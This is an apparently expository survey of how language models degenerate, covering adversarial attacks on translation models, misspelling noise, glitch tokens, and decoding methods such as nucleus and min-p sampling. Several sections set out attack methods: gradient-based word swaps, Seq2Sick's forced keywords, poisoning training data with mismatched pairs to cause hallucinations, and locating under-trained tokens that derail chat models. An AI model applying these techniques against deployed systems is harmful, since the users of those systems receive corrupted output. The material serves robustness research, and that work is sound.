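Suppose a system correctly translates "Der Zug fährt heute nicht" as "The train is not running today". An attacker then swaps two letters in "fährt" to make "färht". The table shows three invented outputs for the altered sentence, with each output's word-overlap F1 score against the correct translation.

| New output | F1 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| There is no train service today | 0.50 | Correct |
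| The train is running today | 0.91 | Opposite meaning |
| The footballer had never known such a win | 0.14 | Unrelated |

Counting every changed output as a success would include the first output, even though it is correct. A stricter rule that counts only outputs with almost no overlap would include the third but miss the second, which is the most likely to mislead a traveller. People can tell all three apart, but human ratings are slow and expensive.

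The altered input must also keep its meaning. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, combine the two requirements: an attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. Let $s$ be a similarity score between 0 and 1, $x$ and $\hat{x}$ the original and altered sources, $y$ the reference translation, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the model's translations before and after the attack. The relative loss in the output is

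$$d = \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)},$$

or zero if the translation improved. The attack's score is $s(x, \hat{x}) + d$. A score above 1 means that the attack damaged the output more than the input.

For $s$, Michel and colleagues compared automatic measures with human ratings on a six-point scale. BLEU, the usual measure for translation, counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises short outputs. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for French and 0.36 for English. The chrF measure, which counts matching runs of characters, correlated more strongly, at 0.59 and 0.50.

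They then used HotFlip's gradient estimate to change up to three words per sentence. These are the average results, measured with chrF, for one French-to-English network:

| Allowed replacement | Source similarity | Loss in output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

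Attacks that could substitute any word damaged the translation most, but they damaged the source sentence about as much. Only letter swaps scored above 1 on every model and language pair. In one case, swapping letters in three words of a French sentence about lawsuits reduced the whole English translation to "de plus". However, chrF is biased towards letter swaps because a scrambled word keeps most of its characters, and chrF scores for the swapped sentences had a correlation of only 0.38 with human ratings.

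### Typing errors in translation

Misspellings can badly damage a generator's output even when no one searches for the most harmful ones. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added errors to French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks and translated them into English with three networks. They made the synthetic errors with simple rules, such as swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key. For natural errors, they collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays, then replaced every word that had a recorded mistake with a misspelled version. The table shows BLEU scores, out of 100, for German.

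| System | Clean | Natural errors | Swapped letters | Adjacent key | Fully scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

These texts contain far more errors than ordinary typing does. The natural errors changed about 40% of the German words, while the letter swaps changed every word of four or more letters and the wrong keys changed every word. Natural errors may look less harmful than the others partly because they changed fewer words. BLEU also doesn't distinguish nonsense from merely poor translations.

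Some of the outputs were clearly nonsense. Belinkov and Bisk gave the systems a German version of the well-known scrambled text about how the order of letters in a word doesn't matter. A German speaker who didn't know the text translated it easily. Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output, and char2char's output repeated the claim that Cambridge University was one of the most important features of Cambridge University.

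Natural errors in German text lowered Google Translate's score from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting a spell-checker's first suggestions raised it only to 25.0. On Czech, the suggestions lowered the score slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2.

Training on errors worked well, but mainly for errors of the same kind. After training on wrong-key errors, charCNN scored 33.3 BLEU on German text with wrong keys but only 13.9 on text with natural errors. Training on natural errors raised the score on natural errors to 34.6, but the training and test misspellings came from the same list, so the network had already seen many of them. Training on scrambled words and wrong keys together recovered only about 8% of the BLEU lost to natural errors in German.

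*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on a broader mixture of artificial errors, including the inserted characters that Belinkov and Bisk had left out, transferred better to natural errors. It recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the lost score. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate collection of noisy text from the web.

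### Translations unrelated to the source

Adding a single word to the input can sometimes make the output completely unrelated to it. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) called such outputs hallucinations. They inserted one token into a source sentence, looked for a drastic change in the translation, and found hallucinations in many common variants of translation networks. Training on altered sentences made hallucinations significantly less frequent. They also found unusual patterns in the networks' attention and suspected that the decoder, the part that writes the translation, was unstable, but fixes based on this idea gave inconclusive results.

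Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted this test to ask which sentences are vulnerable. They put a common word $t$ in front of a source sentence $x$ with reference $y$. Let $M$ be the model and $B$ a version of BLEU scaled from 0 to 1. The output counts as a hallucination if

$$B(M(x), y) > 0.09 \quad \text{and} \quad B(M(t; x), M(x)) < 0.01.$$

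The first condition is that the original translation somewhat resembles the reference, and the second is that the new translation shares almost nothing with the original.

They hypothesised that hallucinations come from sentences the network has memorised instead of learning to translate. To measure memorisation, they trained ten networks on random subsets of 160,000 German-English pairs. A pair's memorisation value is the average score on its source sentence from networks trained with the pair, minus the average from networks trained without it. For example, if these averages are 0.9 and 0.2, the value is 0.7.

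Raunak and colleagues then put 30 common words, one at a time, in front of each of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones. At least one word caused a hallucination for 51 of the memorised sentences but only one of the random ones. Of the 3,000 insertions in each group, 431 caused hallucinations with memorised sentences and one did with random sentences. An attacker who knows which sentences are memorised can therefore cause a hallucination with very little searching.

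The size of the difference depends on the measure of memorisation. With BLEU instead of chrF the counts were 42 and 2, and with exact matches they were 8 and 4. Memorised sentences also tend to be odd in other ways. One such sentence is "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the reference "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". If the network switched to "yum, yum, yum, yum", the translation would be correct, but the test would count it as a hallucination because no words match. The experiment therefore shows an association, and some of it may be due to how the test counts hallucinations.

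### Adding bad pairs to the training data

The evidence about training data is stronger because Raunak and colleagues changed the data themselves. They added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the 160,000 good ones in four patterns and trained a new network on each mixture. They then read each network's translations of 21 unaltered sentences. The table gives the number of hallucinations.

| Added pairs | German to English | English to German |
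|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different wrong translation | 7 | 3 |
| 21 wrong translations, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 9 | 2 |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different wrong translations | 16 | 10 |

The count in the last row covers only repetitive outputs. The fourth pattern, which repeated each of 21 wrong pairs 1,000 times, made the network reproduce those wrong translations exactly.

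Different patterns caused different kinds of nonsense. One test sentence says that a situation is unpleasant and that "we" want to avoid it in future. The network that had seen the same translations attached to many sources wrote that a football player had never experienced such a victory. In German-to-English translation, eight of its nine hallucinations were exact copies of sentences from the training data. The network that had seen many translations for each source wrote that "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades", and went on in the same way. If a source sentence has 1,000 unrelated translations, it gives no information about the next word, so the network probably learned to fall back on common phrases. (Generators also repeat themselves on ordinary prompts without such training data.)

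BLEU scores on the ordinary test set barely changed. The German-to-English network with no added pairs scored 33.7, and the one with the most repetitive outputs scored 34.0, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would not notice the problem. The experiment shows that mismatched pairs can cause hallucinations, but not that they cause most hallucinations in deployed systems. The test was also small, and the 16 repetitive outputs came from source sentences that the network was trained on with 1,000 wrong translations each.

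Training on machine translations can spread hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues had networks retranslate the original training sentences, then automatically counted suspected hallucinations. The count was 41 in the original data, 120 in translations from the network trained on clean data, and 688 in translations from the network that had learned to attach the same translations to many sources.

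Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, found that hallucinations often accompany poor word vectors in the part of the network that reads the source, and weaknesses in the attention that links source and output. These findings are compatible with the training-data explanation, since bad training pairs could produce the poor vectors. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) provides 3,415 human-annotated translations for studying hallucinations that occur without altered input. Automatic detectors selected many of these translations, so they can't be used to estimate how often hallucinations occur.

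### Seq2Sick and forced keywords

An attacker may want more than an arbitrary error. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, used gradients to pursue two goals in summarisation and translation: an output that shares no word with the original one, and an output that contains chosen keywords. Let $z_t^{(w)}$ be the network's score for word $w$ at position $t$, and $s_t$ the word originally there. For the first goal, the program minimises

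$$\sum_t \max\left\{-\epsilon, \; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\right\}.$$

Each term becomes negative once another word beats the original word at that position, and $\epsilon$ stops the program from pushing any one position further than necessary. For a keyword $k$, it minimises

$$\min_t \max\left\{-\epsilon, \; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\right\},$$

which becomes negative once the keyword wins at any position. With several keywords, the program skips positions that another keyword already occupies.

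At each step, the program adjusts the input words' vectors, with a penalty that keeps most words unchanged, and moves each changed vector to that of a real word. Moving to real words at every step is essential. When Cheng and colleagues looked up the nearest words only at the end of the search, they failed to produce the keywords for any of the 100 sentences they tried. The results below are for news summaries, with inputs averaging 30 words, and English-to-German translation, with inputs averaging 11.5 words.

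| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translation: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared words | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The first row overstates the attack's success because the scoring only compared words in the same position. One summary changed from "asia's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world". Both contain "a", "the" and "world", but the attack counted as a success because none of these words kept its position. The new summary isn't nonsense, since the article describes a prime minister with a bold vision for his country.

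Many of the altered inputs also lost their meaning. To get the words "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages in North Korea, the program changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". A summary of that garbled sentence could reasonably mention police and an arrest. Cheng and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to check whether 500 altered sentences had kept their meaning, and its result changed for only 2.2% of them. But a sentence can keep its sentiment even if its subject changes completely. Under the standard that Michel and colleagues later proposed, people would need to judge many of these successful attacks before they counted as model errors.

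### Tokens that the model hardly saw in training

Some strings make a model produce nonsense because of how developers build its vocabulary. Before training, a program usually creates the vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. If a string appears many times in the text used for this step but hardly at all in the model's training text, it gets its own token but the model barely learns how to use it. People call these glitch tokens, or under-trained tokens. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

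Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find them from the model's weights in three steps:

1. They exclude tokens that ordinary text can never produce and pieces of characters that can't stand alone.
2. They rank the rest by how untrained their vectors look. Many models have separate vectors for reading and writing a token. Training often shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so the reading vector of a token that never appears drifts towards zero, and a short vector is a warning sign. Other models use one vector for both purposes. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that are not the next word, which pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused to get $u$, and compute each token's distance from it, where $E_i$ is the vector of token $i$:

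$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\|E_i\| \, \|u\|}.$$

3. They take the most suspicious 2% and give the model three prompts that should make it repeat the token. If its probability stays below 1% every time, they count it as confirmed.

On OLMo, an open model with public training data, the vector measures closely tracked how often each token appeared in training. Testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, about 90% of which ranked in the top 2% on these measures.

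| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 2,966 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 5,117 |

The first three rows support the explanation. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's vocabulary but had different training data, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", which is not confirmed for GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's vocabulary and training data came from the same dataset, and only ten tokens failed. A single document can create a bad token. In StarCoder2, a code model, several came from one file that repeated a long string of mock Latin.

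To test how chat models handle such tokens, Land and Bartolo put them in a list of "passwords" in Python code and asked the models to copy each password exactly, on its own line. A person could do this without understanding the strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o replaced many of the tokens with invented text and then could not tell the original from the replacement, or began repeating themselves. GPT-4o has a different vocabulary with its own bad tokens, including a Chinese character that appears to make the model end its output. Some tokens from Claude 2's vocabulary caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to do so in Claude 3, which probably has a different vocabulary.

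*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three later methods for finding these tokens. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of similar token vectors, GlitchProber looks for unusual attention and activity in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), GlitchMiner, unlike earlier methods, doesn't need to assume what a bad token's vector looks like. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs the problem by splitting the affected text into different tokens, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

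### What ordinary typing can trigger

Under-trained tokens are almost by definition rare in ordinary text, so an attacker usually has to look them up. Some still appear in user input because it differs from the training text. GPT-2's tokens for the tab and the carriage return appear untrained, and most of the under-trained tokens in Mistral's models are runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return. Windows puts this character at the end of every line, so someone who pastes code from a Windows file could trigger the problem by accident.

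Chan and colleagues tested typing errors more recently, though on small models that continue a text rather than translate it. Besides wrong-key errors and random tokens, they tested four other kinds of change. At a rate of 5%, random characters changed the smallest GPT-2's output by 0.54 on the scale where 0 means identical, slightly more than wrong keys did. Replacing 5% of words with random ones changed it by 0.21, replacing them with synonyms by 0.13, and shuffling a stretch of 5% of the tokens by 0.11. Character errors therefore changed the output much more than edits to whole words or tokens did, though they also affected more words.

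These figures measure how much the output changes, not how bad it is, so they can't show how often a typing error produces nonsense. When a user reports a strange reply from a chatbot, a fault in the serving software could also be the cause.

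## Comparing ways of choosing the next word

The main evidence on how the decoding method affects degeneration comes from Holtzman and colleagues, who compared nine decoding settings on GPT-2 Large. Their own method, nucleus sampling, is still widely used.

### The unreliable tail

At each step, GPT-2 gives some probability to every one of about 50,000 tokens. Most of them would make no sense in context, and each has a tiny probability, but together they add up. Suppose the bad tokens have a total probability of 2% at every step. The chance that random sampling avoids all of them in a text of 200 tokens is

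$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8%, and the average text contains four. Each bad token also becomes part of the text that the network continues from, which can lead it further astray. Holtzman and colleagues call these low-probability tokens the unreliable tail.

Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail but never removes it. Truncation does remove it, by setting the probability of some tokens to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set $V^{(p)}$ for which

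$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid \text{text so far}) \ge p.$$

Both methods then divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they sum to 1, and draw a token at random.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and $p$ is 0.9. The top two tokens total only 0.80 and the top three total 0.95, so the program keeps three. Dividing their probabilities by 0.95 gives 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. Top-k with $k = 2$ would keep two tokens, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375.

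Top-k keeps a fixed number of candidates, which is a weakness because the number of sensible continuations varies. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) contrasts "The capital of France is" with "The story begins with". With $k = 40$, the program keeps about 39 poor candidates after the first phrase and may discard good ones after the second. A nucleus shrinks to one or two tokens when one continuation dominates and can grow to about a thousand tokens when many are plausible.

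### GPT-2's passages compared with human text

The 5,000 passages for each method continued openings of up to 40 tokens and ran to at most 200 tokens. Holtzman and colleagues compared them with human text on five measures:

- **Perplexity** is the inverse of the typical probability per token (the geometric mean) under GPT-2. Human text has a perplexity of 12.38, so its typical token has a probability of about 8%.
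- **Self-BLEU** measures how many short runs of words a passage shares with the other passages. A high score means little variety.
- **The Zipf coefficient** describes how steeply word frequency falls from common words to rare ones.
- **Repetition** is the share of passages that end with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times.
- **HUSE** combines probability with human ratings. Twenty people rated how typical each of 200 texts per method seemed, and a simple classifier used the ratings and the model's probabilities to separate machine text from human text. A high score means that it mostly failed.

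| Method | Repetition | Perplexity | HUSE | Zipf | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 | – | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 | – | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Beam search, $b = 16$ | 28.94% | 1.48 | – | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Randomised beam search, $b = 16$ | 0.32% | 19.20 | – | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Sampling, $t = 0.9$ | 0.66% | 10.25 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
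| Top-k, $k = 40$ | 0.78% | 6.88 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Top-k, $k = 640$ | 0.28% | 13.82 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Top-k, $k = 40$, $t = 0.7$ | 8.86% | 3.48 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.95$ | 0.36% | 13.13 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Greedy decoding ended in a loop in almost three quarters of passages. Its typical token had a probability of 67%, compared with 8% for human text. Unrestricted sampling almost never looped, but its typical token had a probability of only 4%. The better truncation settings, like human text, fall between the two.

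The table is strong evidence for truncation but weak evidence that nucleus sampling beats top-k with a large $k$. The repetition rates of 0.28% and 0.36% amount to 14 and 18 loops in 5,000 passages, a difference that could easily be chance. The HUSE scores of 0.94 and 0.97 are also close. Holtzman and colleagues reply that a large $k$ makes the probability of the text vary widely, which they take as a sign of incoherent passages.

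The HUSE scores also come from slightly modified versions of the methods people use. Truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, which drove the scores of top-k and nucleus sampling to nearly zero even though people favoured their texts. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the full distribution back in when they generated the texts for rating. With $p = 0.95$, up to 5% of the full distribution lies outside the nucleus, so a 200-token text would contain an average of up to $200 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 1$ token from outside it.

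### Failures of search and failures of the model

Beam search can miss the most probable text, but this does not explain why its output loops. Perplexity measurements show that human text is much less probable per token than beam search output, so a search that found still more probable text would move further from human writing.

Even a perfect model would produce unnaturally predictable text to some degree if its output were chosen to maximise probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it occurs less than once in 30,000 attempts, and a typical sequence has about ten tails. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that language is similar, because people avoid stating the obvious and so regularly choose words that are hard to predict. Unnaturally predictable text therefore does not by itself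 show that the model's probabilities are wrong.

Unrestricted sampling gives clearer evidence of a fault in the model. It involves no search and, by drawing one token after another, produces each text exactly as often as the model's probabilities imply. If those probabilities matched human writing, the samples would have the same perplexity as human text on average. Their perplexity is 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text, so the model must give too much probability to text that people would not write.

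Output statistics can't identify the cause of such faults. Loops could have high probability because of the training data, the network's design or the way training rewards predictions, and any of these could produce the same statistics. Holtzman and colleagues also found that repeating a phrase raises its probability, but explaining why requires experiments that change the text or the network.

The averages can also hide failures. If half of a text's tokens had a perplexity of 1.5, as in greedy decoding, and the other half had a perplexity of 102, the whole text would have a perplexity of 12.4, almost exactly the human value. Shuffling the words of a human passage would leave its Zipf coefficient unchanged. The repetition measure would miss a loop longer than 66 tokens, because such a loop can't occur three times in 200 tokens.

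### Empty translations

Translation allows a cleaner test of whether an error comes from the search or the model. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, in which the decoder fails to find the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, in which the model scores a worse translation above a better one. To tell them apart, researchers have to know which translation has the highest score.

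Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a model's most probable translation of a sentence. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so the probability can only fall as the text grows. Once the program has a complete translation with probability $\gamma$, it can abandon every partial translation that is already less probable than $\gamma$. It follows the remaining branches one at a time and raises $\gamma$ whenever it finds a better complete translation. The search was fast enough to do this for all 2,169 sentences in an English-to-German test set.

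| Decoding | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, $b = 10$ | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. For example, if a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, its total probability is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 would be more probable, even though the model would produce it only about once in 1,000 random draws. Beam search usually misses the empty translation because many possible first words are more probable than ending immediately, so the program drops it at the first step.

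Beam search's good BLEU score therefore depends on search errors that hide an error in the model. Three other networks had the same fault. Their most probable translation was empty for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences, and the best of the networks had the fewest empty translations. For the network in the table, the most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

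Exact search does worse mostly because its translations are too short. On the 48% of the test set where the search was fast enough, Stahlberg and Byrne made it return translations of the same length as beam search's, and both methods scored 37.0. With the length of the human reference translation, exact search scored 37.9. Setting a minimum length of a quarter of the source sentence helped less, because many of the translations were then only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing the log-probability by the length, a common remedy, corrected the lengths but left exact search at 36.4. Probability is therefore a reasonable guide to a translation's quality once the length is fixed, but in open-ended writing the most probable text of a given length may repeat the same words over and over.

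Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, show how truncation helps. On English-to-French translation, widening the beam from 4 to 320 lowered BLEU from 40.8 to 11.8. They then ran an exact search restricted to tokens in the nucleus at each step, which prevents the text from ending where an ending is improbable. BLEU was 40.6 with $p = 0.6$ and 27.8 with $p = 0.9$. No setting clearly beat an ordinary small beam.

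Open-ended generators can also stop too early. When Holtzman and colleagues ran GPT-2 Large on the prompt about unicorns with a beam of 64 or more, it stopped right after the opening. They found that wider beams seem to reduce repetition largely because they produce shorter texts.

### When truncation removes only impossible tokens

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved a condition under which truncation removes every impossible token. Let $p^*_i$ be the true probability of token $i$ as the next token and $\hat{p}_i$ the model's estimate. Suppose that the estimate is never too low by more than a set amount $\delta$ on a logarithmic scale:

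$$\log p^*_i - \log \hat{p}_i \le \delta \quad \text{for every } i.$$

1. This means that $\hat{p}_i \ge e^{-\delta} p^*_i$ for every token.
2. Consider a token that can't come next, so that its true probability is zero. The other tokens' true probabilities then sum to 1.
3. By step 1, the model's estimates for those other tokens sum to at least $e^{-\delta}$.
4. All the estimates together sum to 1, so at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ is left for the impossible token.

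A program that samples only tokens with a probability above $1 - e^{-\delta}$ can therefore never choose an impossible one.

Guaranteeing that no impossible token passes takes a high cutoff unless the model is very accurate. If the model always gives tokens at least 90% of their true probability, the cutoff has to be 0.1. If it always gives them at least half, the cutoff has to be 0.5, and at most one token can pass. A cutoff of 0.001 is guaranteed to work only if the model never gives a token less than 99.9% of its true probability. The proof assumes the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability goes to a single impossible token. When it is spread over thousands of tokens, a much lower cutoff can still remove most of them. The theorem helps to explain why truncation works, but it doesn't guarantee that the settings people use will remove every impossible token.

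A cutoff also removes good tokens. With a cutoff of 0.1 and an accurate model, a word that people would choose 5% of the time never appears. It is also unclear what "true probability" means for language, and Finlayson and colleagues use the distribution behind internet text as a substitute.

They also tried to replace the cutoff with something more precise. A network like GPT-2 calculates the scores of all its tokens from a much shorter vector, so it can't represent every possible distribution, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns that vector into scores. If a model has minimised its training loss, and no distribution $p$ satisfies both

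$$p_i = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad W^{T} p = W^{T} \hat{p},$$

then token $i$ must have a true probability above zero. This test can keep an improbable token while rejecting a more probable one, which no cutoff can do. In pilot experiments, a method that combined the test with a cutoff did better than cutoffs alone on automatic measures and human ratings, but only at settings close to greedy decoding.

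### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a cutoff that depends on the most probable token. Min-p sampling keeps every token $v$ for which

$$P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\text{max}},$$

where $p_{\text{max}}$ is the highest probability at that step. In the example with four tokens, setting $p_{\text{base}}$ to 0.2 gives a cutoff of 0.10 and keeps the same three tokens as the nucleus.

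The methods differ more at high temperatures, which flatten the distribution. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a definition of a rainbow that breaks off after "dispersion of". At a temperature of 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, this falls to 34.4%, and nucleus sampling includes "water", "moisture" and other poor choices, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

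Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. These are their accuracy figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K:

| Temperature | Nucleus | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Min-p clearly reduces the loss of accuracy at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. But greedy decoding solved 39.4% of the problems, so someone who only wants correct answers has no reason to use those temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues also report that min-p kept Mistral 7B's accuracy between 25% and 29% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Guessing would get 25%.

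They also asked people to rate stories for quality and variety, and concluded that min-p "consistently scored higher" than nucleus sampling. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the ratings and found that the original paper had left out those for sampling without truncation, a third of the total. At a temperature of 1 and the settings meant to give more variety, the average quality scores out of 10 were 8.02 for min-p, 7.96 without truncation and 7.67 for nucleus sampling.

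Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with the two alternatives on both ratings at three temperatures, which makes 12 tests. Five favoured min-p at the usual 5% significance level, but only one did after a correction for the number of tests. If min-p had no advantage, chance would produce an average of 0.6 positive results, so five suggests that it has some advantage, but not that it is "consistently" better. The original analysis had also pooled these ratings with ones from settings meant to give less variety. In those settings, nucleus sampling used $p = 0.1$, which is close to greedy decoding, and scored very poorly.

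Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, using different settings and longer stories, and say that it supports their conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p was ahead only at settings where it scored lower than it did at others. They also tested a range of models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures and compared each method's best result after trying the same number of settings for each. Min-p was about level with the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, it was ahead on two of 12 models.

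The original results from an automatic judge are similarly fragile. Min-p's best setting won 56.5% of comparisons against ordinary sampling, but only 52.9% when Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with a different random seed. The margin of error was 3.7 points for both results. They also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, because their search had returned many false matches.

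Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing methods at a fixed temperature because users often choose the temperature first. That justifies recommending min-p to someone who wants a high temperature, but it doesn't show that min-p beats other methods at their best settings. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) supports this reading. With ChatGPT-5 as the judge, stories from nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ won 51% of comparisons against min-p at a temperature of 1.5. Stories sampled at 1.5 without truncation won none. Papers on newer methods still use both min-p and nucleus sampling as baselines. In *Beyond Truncation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score from automatic judges was 14.1 with min-p and 13.0 with nucleus sampling, but the nucleus scores varied by about two points.

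### Decoding in 2026

According to Aboulalaâ, chatbots no longer use beam search and normally combine temperature with nucleus sampling. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the temperature to 1.0 by default for developers, but don't disclose the settings they use in their own chat products. Companies that release open models usually recommend settings for each one. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) lists a temperature of 0.6, $k = 20$ and $p = 0.95$ for Qwen3-Next Thinking, and a temperature of 1.1 and $p = 0.95$ for Seed-OSS.

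Anthropic cut off slightly more of the tail in May 2025, when it lowered its default $p$ from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors (*Release Notes*, 2025). Some providers have since stopped letting developers choose the sampling settings for some models. *AIDABench* (2026) notes that DeepSeek V3.2 ignores these settings in its thinking mode. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting the temperature, top-p or top-k can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026.

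The choice of decoding method probably matters less for these models than it did for GPT-2. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that scores typically varied by less than 10% across decoding settings for aligned models, which have had further training to behave as developers intend, and by up to 31% for base models, which lack that training. Aligned models concentrate their probability on fewer tokens, so there are fewer likely tokens to choose from. GPT-2 is a base model, so the large differences that Holtzman and colleagues measured are a poor guide to how much the decoding method would affect a current chatbot.

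Degeneration still occurs often enough for developers to work around it. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) used each model's recommended settings almost everywhere, but gave Google's Gemma models a repetition penalty of 1.3 because of known decoding problems. Such a penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which can break a loop but also makes appropriate repetition less likely.

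## Experiments on why repetition feeds itself

Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that a phrase becomes more probable with each repetition. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) called this effect self-reinforcement and measured it by writing the repetitions themselves.

### Repeating a sentence one hundred times

Xu and colleagues used a network about the size of GPT-2 Large, trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. The rate in Wikitext-103 is 0.02%.

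Take the sentence "I love oranges." The first time it occurs, the network has to predict "oranges" from "I love". The second time, it predicts "oranges" from "I love oranges. I love". Xu and colleagues repeated each sentence 100 times and compared every token's probability with its probability in the first copy. Let $p_{n,l}$ be the probability of token $l$ after $n$ complete copies, in a sentence of $L$ tokens. They used three measures, averaged over many sentences:

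- **Average token probability:** $\text{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l p_{n,l}$.
- **Rate of increase:** $\text{IP}_n$ is the share of tokens for which $p_{n,l} > p_{0,l}$.
- **Winner rate:** $\text{WR}_n$ is the share of tokens that have become more probable and are also the network's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

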